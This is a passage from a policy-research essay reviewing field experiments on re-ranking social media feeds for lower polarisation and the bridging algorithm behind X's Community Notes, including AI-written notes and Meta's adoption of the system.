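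The team had committed in advance to pooling all five rankers and comparing them with the control group. Its index of affective polarisation combined the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The pooled index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small change. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties was about 40 points, and the rankers narrowed it by about 1.5. The long-term trend in the United States is for the gap to grow by about 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues conclude that the rankers reversed about two and a half years of growth.

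The thermometer result is weaker than this comparison suggests. If the rankers had no effect, a difference of 1.5 points or more would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, and these two shifts contributed about equally to the fall in the index. Neither was statistically significant on its own. Both count as lower polarisation, but a legislator who hopes for more goodwill might not welcome the second.

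The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. News knowledge did not change either. The team altered some of five recent headlines and asked participants which were true, and even the people who received extra news did no better. One secondary measure, general trust in other people, improved by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

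Participants reported worse experiences on the platforms. They answered four questions about whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, encountered something that affected them negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that negative news can upset people, that content contradicting their preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. A regulator who judged feeds by what users say about them might therefore reject *Add News*, even though it was among the best of the five on polarisation.

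### Which rankers worked

Only two rankers reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount when the team tested them one at a time. *Add News* lowered the index by 0.044 standard deviations and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* by 0.042. The estimates for the other three were also negative, but could be due to chance.

The rankers' names can be misleading. The two with "bridging" in their titles reward qualities of the text, such as reasoning and curiosity, so they are closer to tests of deliberation. *Diverse Approval* is the one that fits the usual definition of bridging, because it scored each post by the lower of its two party ratings. The same rule put the fairly popular post D ahead of the divisive post C. *Diverse Approval* had the smallest estimated effect of the five rankers, at 0.011 standard deviations.

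That result is poor for bridging, but not decisive. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about 0.046 to an increase of 0.024, so *Diverse Approval* could have worked as well as *Add News* or made matters slightly worse. A language model also guessed Democrats' and Republicans' approval from the text, and the team did not systematically check the guesses. Community Notes uses ratings from actual users, so the two systems may perform quite differently.

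The experiment's extension could not work on phones, where most social media use happens, and it left in place images and videos that had no text. Both limits probably made the measured effects smaller than a platform could achieve by changing its own ranking.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the sample, and only 3,739 completed the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison with the control group is probably fair. Those who stayed may still differ from other users, and about 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

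The team named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more false positives would occur only about 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The polarisation result alone is less certain. The strictest common correction for testing ten outcomes lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and the decline in user experience meets that threshold but the fall in polarisation does not.

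Much of the effect may also depend on X. When the team left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankers started, the estimated reduction in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample made any effect harder to detect, so re-ranking Facebook and Reddit may still reduce polarisation, but this result makes the experiment weaker evidence for a rule that covers all platforms.

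### Fewer hostile posts

A shorter experiment on X tested a narrower change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find political posts that express hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The model checked each post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased readings of politicised facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. (*Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.)

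The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of changed feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feed, and that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the treatment group received extra hostile posts that matched their politics, and saw 23% more.

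People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on the thermometer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs did. Each result is only just statistically significant. Together they are more convincing than either would be alone, because a flaw in the method that made everyone seem friendlier could not explain why extra hostile posts had the reverse effect. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, but these differences had disappeared when the researchers asked again after the experiment.

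Stray and colleagues call the 2.1 points similar to their own 1.5, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between the two parties. The samples also differ, because Piccardi and colleagues admitted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. They measured attitudes the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

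For comparison, Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which Facebook users agreed to follow news outlets from the other political side, which reduced their polarisation by about 1 point. In a review they also cite, other methods reduced partisan hostility by 5.4 points on average. Most of those methods were one-off encounters, which are hard to offer to millions of people and may have effects that fade. A ranking change has a smaller effect, but a platform can apply it to every user and leave it running.

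### Switching the algorithm off

The best-known feed experiments found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, according to Stray and colleagues. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. In separate studies, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts and demoted posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw, and people who were given it used the platforms less.

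This kind of comparison depends on what the control group sees. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that a platform can modify its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. If Meta made its ordinary feed less inflammatory around the election, the control group received part of the treatment, and the study would understate the usual algorithm's effects. Chhandak Bagchi, Filippo Menczer and others raised a similar objection in a 2024 response to the chronological-feed study.

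Even without that problem, the null results would be weak evidence about the effects of ranking for accuracy or bridging. A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking without substituting one with a better aim. If the accounts a person follows post a lot of abuse, the feed will still show it. Piccardi and colleagues think broad changes like this have produced mixed results because they affect polarising posts only indirectly.

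Gauthier and colleagues found another possible explanation in an experiment they ran on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

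Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed people's political opinions. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine. A combined measure of their attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party identification.

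The content of the feeds helps explain the shift. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. They would then have seen more conservative posts even in a chronological feed, because that feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows.

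This could explain why switching an algorithm off appears to do nothing. By the time researchers intervene, the algorithm may have influenced whom people follow for years, and a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts. A legal right to a chronological feed would have the same limitation for existing users, although it might do more for new ones. The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control, and might have reacted differently to the same posts. The shift in opinion also seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents.

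Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions that most feed experiments leave out. If they had asked only about affective polarisation, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect. Views on a current investigation or war are easier to change than long-held feelings about the parties, so null results on polarisation do not show that a feed has no effect on people's opinions.

### Results by aim

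Users can also set the aim themselves, as in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments on value-ranked feeds. In one experiment, each person's values came from a questionnaire. In the other, people adjusted the controls and watched the feed change. Combining several values made a feed harder to recognise, but only up to a point. Neither experiment tested whether months of reading a feed ranked for caring or tolerance would make anyone more caring or tolerant.

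The table sorts the main results by aim. "No clear change" means the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Polarisation figures are in standard deviations, and time figures are in minutes a day on a desktop computer.

| Aim | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *Add News*: up to 15% of the feed from reliable outlets | Polarisation −0.044; no clear change in news knowledge | Facebook −0.38; no clear change on X or Reddit |
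| Deliberation | *Uprank Bridging*: constructive posts and comments move up | No clear change | No clear change on any platform |
| Deliberation, with less hostility | *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*: hostile items also move down | Polarisation −0.042 | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.22, X +0.48 |
| Bridging | *Diverse Approval*: political posts replaced by ones predicted to suit both parties | No clear change | X −0.51; no clear change on Facebook or Reddit |
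| Bridging, by correcting stereotypes | *Challenging Stereotypes*: the most political fifth replaced | No clear change | Facebook −0.46, X +0.36; no clear change on Reddit |
| Bridging, by reducing hostility (Piccardi and colleagues) | 91% fewer hostile posts | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer | No clear change |
| Chosen by each user (Jahanbakhsh and colleagues) | Order almost unrelated to X's | Not measured | Not measured |
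| None: algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | More news, fewer activists | No clear change | No clear change |

The evidence is weakest for feeds ranked for accuracy. *Add News* selected reliable outlets but did not check individual claims, and its one clear success was on polarisation. No experiment in the table shows that a more accurate feed leaves people better informed. This may be partly because the headline test had five questions about the week's biggest stories, which can miss a lot of what people learn.

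The evidence is strongest for demoting hostile posts, which lowered polarisation in the ten-day study and, when combined with promoting constructive posts, in the six-month study. Promoting constructive posts alone had no clear effect. However, the two Jigsaw-based rankers did not differ significantly, so the six-month study doesn't show whether demotion caused the reduction.

There is currently more evidence for a duty to demote angry political speech than for a duty to promote bridging or good reasoning. This is awkward for lawmakers because the duty to demote sounds less acceptable. Most angry political speech is legal, and free speech critics would attack a duty to demote it first.

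### What trials on individuals miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else kept the normal feed, so the politicians, journalists and friends whose posts those individuals read had no reason to write differently. Ovadya's main argument for bridging, that a ranking changes what people choose to post, therefore remains untested. If he is right, the trials underestimate the effect of a platform-wide change. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects for this reason, and because less polarised people tend to share less polarising posts. But creators might learn to phrase hostile posts in constructive language, and a platform-wide change could then do less than the trials suggest.

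Trials on individuals also can't show how a ranking changes public debate as a whole, such as whether supporters of different parties still follow the same news outlets. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) studies this with a computer model built from retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022.

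The model has two stages. The exposure stage estimates how many posts each user sees in a month, then divides these views among the leaders according to how often each leader posts and what similar users have retweeted. The engagement stage gives each view some chance of leading to a retweet, depending on how the user treated that leader in the previous month. Because the stages are separate, the researchers can change what people see without changing their behaviour, or the reverse. The fitted model described users' retweets better than repeating the previous month's pattern in 54 of 55 months. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy.

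Pisani and colleagues then simulated a chronological feed for everyone. Users spread their attention over more leaders, and the audiences of different groups of leaders overlapped more. Segregation fell in every simulation. Modularity, which measures how neatly a network splits into separate clusters, dropped by 0.11 on average. When only a random 10% of users had the chronological feed, segregation still fell in 86% of simulations. Two interventions aimed at users' behaviour, short videos about manipulation techniques and reminders to think about accuracy, hardly changed segregation. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the videos and reminders affected only posts from untrustworthy sources.

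If the model is right, the chronological-feed experiments missed a real effect because they asked individuals about their feelings. But that conclusion rests on strong assumptions. Under the simulated chronological feed, people see only leaders they retweeted the month before, and nobody in the model can start retweeting a new leader. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm probably influenced opinion by changing whom people follow, and the model leaves out such changes. It also takes the leaders' posts as given, so it cannot test Ovadya's argument any better than the trials can.

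Less segregation does not necessarily mean less hostility either. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which seeing more from the other side reduced polarisation and another in which doing so increased polarisation. Opposing groups that read the same news may find more to disagree about.

Some researchers simulate whole societies of users with language models. The simulated users can react to one another, but Pisani and colleagues say that checking such simulations against the collective behaviour of real users remains an open problem. For now, simulations are more useful for choosing which rankings to test than for predicting what a law would achieve.

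### What another aim costs the platform

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also measured whether the new rankings reduced the time people actively spent on each platform. In the pooled results, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). Participants spent little time on these sites on their computers, only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X. Total time on the three fell by about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

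Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing algorithm is not always best for business, since users spent more time on X with most of the alternatives. They could be right, but the pooled figure for X should be treated with caution. On every platform, the published effects for all five rankers together are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone, and the paper does not explain why. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of about 0.13 minutes, less than half the pooled figure. *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by half a minute a day, or about 17%.

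The minutes might also mislead a company or a legislator for other reasons. The extension altered all three feeds at once, so some people who found Facebook duller may have moved to X. If so, that part of X's gain would disappear if X alone changed its ranking. The team also did not record time on phones. Minutes are only a rough guide to revenue, although the experiment left advertisements in their usual places.

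Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their study was too small to rule out losses that a company would care about. In the 2024 version of the paper, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. These relative falls of 16% and 38% could be due to chance, and the number of daily visits hardly differed. The researchers think that any effect is probably small.

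Removing the platform's ranking altogether seems to reduce engagement more than changing it does. Meta's users spent less time on its platforms when their feed was chronological. On X, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed. The drop among those who moved the other way was smaller and not significant. In the Italian model, the chronological feed lowered retweets on average but raised them in about a third of the months. Pisani and colleagues designed a ranking that increased retweets and diversity while reducing segregation, but its gains on the last two measures were only about a tenth as large.

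A mandate therefore need not threaten the business model, and a targeted change may provoke less resistance than a ban on personalisation. Some companies would still be more willing than others. X might lose little by complying, or even gain. Facebook may be less willing, because every ranker that significantly changed the time people spent there reduced it.

Even a loss of a few per cent is a lot of money for a company of Meta's size. If a 7% fall in time spent on Facebook cost Meta 7% of its roughly $650 million in daily revenue, it would lose about $45 million a day. After little more than three weeks, compliance would have cost more than a $1 billion fine. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Meta also earns money from Instagram and could show more advertisements per minute. Even so, complying would be against Facebook's interest if the only penalty were a single fine. Repeated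 penalties would give it more reason to comply.

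## What a bridging rule has done in Community Notes

X's Community Notes system has used a bridging rule since 2022. The rule now covers the whole platform, whereas the feed trials changed what a few thousand scattered people saw. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post for everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021 and later extended it worldwide. By June 2026 about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*.

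### How a note passes

A rater chooses "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The software then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings through one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater position × note position)

The overall mean is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept is one person's leniency. Each rater and each note also has a position on a line with zero in the middle. The software works out these positions from the ratings alone, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing, so people who judge the same notes alike end up close together. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting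 for leniency and shared viewpoint.

X displays a note when its intercept reaches about 0.40 and it passes further checks. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists several. For example, the note's position must lie within 0.5 of zero, and X filters raters by how helpful their past contributions have been. X also runs variants of the model for particular topics and groups of users.

A toy case shows how the formula separates quality from viewpoint. Take an overall mean of 0.5 and two raters, one at +1 and one at −1, who are neither lenient nor strict. The first gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0:

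1 = 0.5 + intercept + position

0 = 0.5 + intercept − position

Adding the equations gives an intercept of 0, and subtracting them gives a position of 0.5. In the model, viewpoint accounts for all of the first rater's approval. If both raters give another note a 1, the same method gives an intercept of 0.5 and a position of 0, and only this second note appears.

In practice, the software shrinks these values towards zero. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each position, as Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. With only two ratings, the second note's intercept falls from 0.5 to 1 ÷ 2.15, or about 0.47. The penalty matters less as ratings accumulate. Because it is five times heavier on intercepts than on positions, the model tends to attribute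 approval to viewpoint when the ratings fit either explanation.

The next table applies the penalties to notes with ten ratings, keeping the overall mean and the raters' positions fixed. It compares the result with the majority rule that Twitter used until February 2022, under which a note needed 84% helpful ratings.

| Ten ratings | Helpful | Intercept | Position | Majority rule | Bridging rule |
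|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters at each end, all say helpful | 100% | 0.49 | 0 | Appears | Appears |
| Five at each end, one at −1 says not helpful | 90% | 0.39 | 0.10 | Appears | Narrowly fails |
| Nine at +1 say helpful, one at −1 says not helpful | 90% | 0.00 | 0.50 | Appears | Fails |
| Ten at +1, all say helpful | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 | Appears | Fails |

A large enough group could publish any note it liked under the majority rule, but under the bridging rule even unanimous support from one side does very little to get a note published. The threshold is also absolute. Post D in the earlier example, which 45% of each side approved of, would rank first in a bridging feed of two posts, but as a note it would have an intercept of about −0.05, too low for it to appear.

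### What a note does to a post

In an early test on its own users, X found that people who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post than people who did not. A test like this can miss part of the effect, because someone who decides not to repost also keeps the post from their followers.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect of notes on whole posts. Between March and June 2023 they followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and a note appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they built a comparison from posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match the post's likes, reposts, replies and views until its note appeared. They then compared the two over the next 48 hours.

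| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because the notes came late. A 46.1% cut in later reposts lowered the total by only 11.6% because about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened. The notes also affected engagement with a post far more than views.

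The comparison posts may differ from the others in ways not visible in their histories. For instance, if raters could not agree on a note, the post may have had more committed supporters, who would have kept sharing it anyway. However, when Slaughter and colleagues treated each note as if it had arrived an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method works.

Notes also seem to affect the people who receive them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, covers studies in which users posted less often after receiving a note, and their later posts showed more signs of careful thought. The notes that do appear are usually accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate.

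### Few notes, and late ones

Most notes never appear. In data up to 1 June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that raters had approved 9.4% of notes and rejected about 3.5%, while the other 87.1% still needed more ratings. The approved share has broadly declined since May 2024.

Notes that succeed often arrive after most people have seen the post. A post on X collects half of its reposts within about six hours. In early 2025, half of the successful notes appeared more than 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*). Some take far longer, which raises the average to 65.7 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025 (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*).

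The bridging rule causes only part of this delay. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, approved notes took a median of 4 hours and 47 minutes to go from submission to approval, which suggests that much of the wait comes before anyone writes the note.

Chuai and colleagues studied 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their approval and disappeared. Once a note appears, it attracts many more ratings. People who usually agree with its author tend to support it and people who usually disagree tend to vote it down, so it loses the agreement that got it published. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential users. Some removals may have been correct, because the first few raters are a small sample and can be wrong.

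Community Notes depends on unpaid work by a fairly small group. Since 2024, the most active 1% of authors have written 36% of the notes that raters approved. Newcomers have also become less likely to stay. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suspected that people give up because their notes never appear, so they compared first-time authors whose notes had narrowly passed or failed. Those who passed were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write again, but the difference could be due to chance.

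### Notes written by AI

In 2025 X began to let developers enrol AI programs as note writers. The programs find posts and draft notes, and human volunteers rate the notes under the same bridging rule. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) examines the programs' first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. It is a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government.

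| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 (7.4%) | 392,451 (92.6%) |
| Share that appeared | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share approved among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share of political notes that appeared | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Ratings spent per successful note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The comparison slightly favours the AI writers. X lets them write only notes that call a post misleading, while about 18% of human notes argue that a post is fine, and X does not publish those. Excluding them would raise the human success rate to about 11% at most. AI writers also choose which posts to write about, so part of their advantage may come from picking easier ones.

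Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one. In several cases Purnell describes, the program had fact-checked a joke. AI notes also got verdicts no faster than human ones, because people still have to rate them. The time to a verdict is measured from when the note is submitted, so it leaves out any time the program saves by finding the post sooner.

Purnell thinks there are many good notes that too few people have rated. If raters reached all 7,040 AI notes in this group and approved them at the same rate as each writer's other notes, the share that appear would rise from 18.0% to 37.7%. This is probably optimistic, because raters choose what to rate, and the notes they have passed over may be duller, less necessary or more divisive than the ones they rated.

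The growth of AI writing has also concentrated note-writing among fewer accounts. Only 24 AI accounts were active in the seven months, yet they produced 13.9% of the successful notes, and R Street says X has not disclosed who runs them or which models they use. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, in a version of their paper from November 2026, say a handful of AI writers now supply most of the notes that raters approve, although they give no figure. The bridging rule offers some protection against a biased writer, since both sides have to approve each note, but less against one who writes fair notes and is selective about which posts to correct.

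### What the change of rule did to contributors

On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced the majority rule with the bridging rule for all contributors at once and announced the change in a banner on the rating screen. Community Notes is therefore one of the few places where researchers can test Ovadya's argument that people adapt to what a system rewards.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 English-language notes. They built a network of who had rated whose notes well or badly, and measured its alignment and antagonism. Alignment is how neatly the network splits into two camps that approve of their own side and disapprove of the other. A score of 0 is what random ratings would produce, and 1 is a perfect split. Antagonism is the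 share of links that are negative.

Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while antagonism rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Contributors rejected one another's work more often, but less along party lines. The extra rejections may be because new contributors must build a record of ratings that match the final outcome before they can write notes, and pointing to a flaw in a bad note is quicker than checking a good note's sources.

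The notes did not clearly improve. Bertani and colleagues picked 160 notes at random, half from each period, and had ten outside evaluators judge each one. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if nothing had changed. Because they picked notes whether or not X had approved them, the test measures the quality of what people wrote and does not show whether the new rule was better at selecting good notes.

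The study had no control group, and the number of people who rated notes roughly doubled in 2022, from 6,155 to 12,813. Newcomers cannot explain the whole shift, because the positions the model assigned to people active in both periods also became less divided, and the network results held when the researchers limited the later period to earlier contributors. News events or other changes on Twitter might still explain part of it. The result gives Ovadya's argument limited support. A bridging rule may have weakened partisan teamwork among people who judge notes, but his prediction concerns people who write posts.

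### More than one kind of disagreement

The formula places each rater at a single point on a line, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared these positions with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries. They found that the line captured the main political divide in each country, even though X developed the system in the United States.

A country can have other divides besides its main one. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, gave every rater and note a second position, and tested how well the model predicted ratings it had not seen. The second position reduced the error by 6.0%, while a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. The first position matches left and right. Notes on COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second. Based on these topics, Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second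 position as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets, but they say that some of the pattern may reflect region or language instead.

The second divide is closely related to which notes appear. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it.

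Adding the second line to the formula would not by itself make these notes pass. Suppose four people rate a note on vaccine safety. One left-wing and one right-wing rater trust health agencies and give it 1. The other two, also one from each side, distrust the agencies and give it 0. Left and right approve equally, so the note's political position is 0. With an overall mean of 0.5, its intercept is also 0 and it fails. A model with two lines would record the disagreement about trust, but the intercept would still be 0. Andreou and Sirivianos found the same in real data, where these notes had low intercepts under both versions of the model. Some of the notes may simply be less helpful.

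X would have to change the publication rule as well as the model. It could publish notes that bridge either divide, which would allow more notes than today, or only those that bridge both, which would be stricter than today. Lawmakers who required "bridging" would face the same choice, because they would have to specify which groups must agree.

Small languages have a simpler problem, which is that they have too few raters to apply the rule. Of the 2.33 million notes in the data, only 1,921 were in Greek script, and these had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the rule itself does not seem to disadvantage Greek. The shortage of raters matters for any European rule that relies on agreement between groups of users,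 since the EU has 24 official languages.

### Contested claims and the case for silence

A rule that requires agreement is of little use where people are determined to disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that appeared | All notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
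| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation succeeded 39% of the time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system neglects divisive posts by design, and that this endangers elections.

A low success rate could also mean that notes about elections are worse, so it helps to look at individual cases. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes one in which the facts were easy to check. After the Los Angeles primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before it added his. County records showed that he gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The federal prosecutor in Los Angeles,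 a Trump administration official, also called the claim false.

DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes, some written by AI programs, corrected the claim. None of the 60 appeared. The notes had plenty of ratings, but raters remained divided. DiResta concludes that a party's supporters can in effect veto a fact if enough of them are committed to the opposite belief.

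In emergencies, delay is a more visible problem than disagreement. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) is a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. It examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, and the median delay was 46 hours.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) fed simulated ratings into X's published code. They found that it held back many helpful notes when raters were partisan, and that a small minority of hostile raters could block notes they disliked. Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones. In X's data, de la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence of successful foreign manipulation, but they did find that some notes disappeared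 after influencers urged their followers to vote them down.

Defenders of the system can reply that people accept it because it is cautious. De la Fuente and colleagues report that people across the political spectrum trust the notes, including some whose own posts have received one. The researchers suspect that this trust would decline if notes appeared more often on divisive posts. Professional fact-checkers take on such posts, and many people on the side they rule against dismiss them as biased. On this view, a system that shows no notes on the most bitter disputes can still do good elsewhere, and it keeps the credibility it would lose by taking them on.

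This is a reasonable defence of Community Notes as one tool among several. DiResta supports it on those terms and says it works very well on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images. The argument is less convincing as a defence of relying on notes alone, because readers may take the absence of a note to mean that a post is true. Purnell is more hopeful, and argues that AI writers can word political notes so that both sides accept them. AI notes on politics succeed more often than human ones, which supports his view, but in Los Angeles both failed.

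### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The design follows X's and uses the same published algorithm, but notes must also comply with Meta's content rules. Meta still removes some misinformation, such as claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

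Far less is known about how well Meta's version works. In 2025 Meta reported about 15,000 notes from 70,000 contributors since the launch, and Truong and colleagues put the share of notes published at about 6%. They used simulations based on X's code partly because Meta gave outsiders no access to its data.

Meta also asked the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out of a wider launch. The Board's reply, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), advised against introducing notes in countries with crises or protracted conflicts, and against an initial launch in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. It urged extreme caution where the divisions behind political violence do not fit along a single line. If the main conflict is between ethnic groups but the model divides users by party, a note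 that insults a minority could win approval from members of the majority in both parties and count as bridging the divide.

The Board could not test any of this. Meta gave it some summary figures in confidence, but the detailed data that Meta plans to publish was not yet available. In its formal response of June 2026, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta accepted the main recommendation in part and promised to consider the Board's criteria. It said it was still considering expansion beyond the United States.

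### From notes to feeds

X and Meta each adopted a bridging rule without a law requiring it. Purnell argues that American free speech protections and limits on platforms' liability made Community Notes possible, and he calls them "the most productive contribution policymakers can make". But the adoption of bridging for notes is only limited evidence that companies would choose it for the feed, where it could hurt them more. A new ranking objective would affect every post, whereas notes appear on a small fraction of posts and reduce the total views of those posts by about 5.5%.

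X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the rule in a way they cannot check a feed. In one test, Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated the notes' intercepts and compared random pairs of one published and one rejected note. The published note had the higher intercept in about 99% of pairs. A regulator could repeat this test without X's help, as long as X keeps releasing the data. The public files held 212.9 million usable ratings in June 2026, but only 55.7 million by 5 July. X keeps only the latest release online, so nobody can now download the June data to repeat the full study. A legal duty to publish the data could prevent such losses, even if the law let the company choose its own rule.

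The hardest part of Community Notes to transfer to a feed is the freedom to leave a question open. Community Notes can leave almost nine in ten notes without a verdict and not move the posts they are attached to, but a feed has to rank every post. A feed would also have to rely on likes and replies, or ask people to rate posts, because few users judge what they read as deliberately as a volunteer rates a note. In Los Angeles, disagreement between raters left a false claim uncorrected. In a feed ranked by the same rule, that disagreement could have pushed down the false claim, but also posts that gave the correct count.

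## Does a mandated measure survive being optimised?

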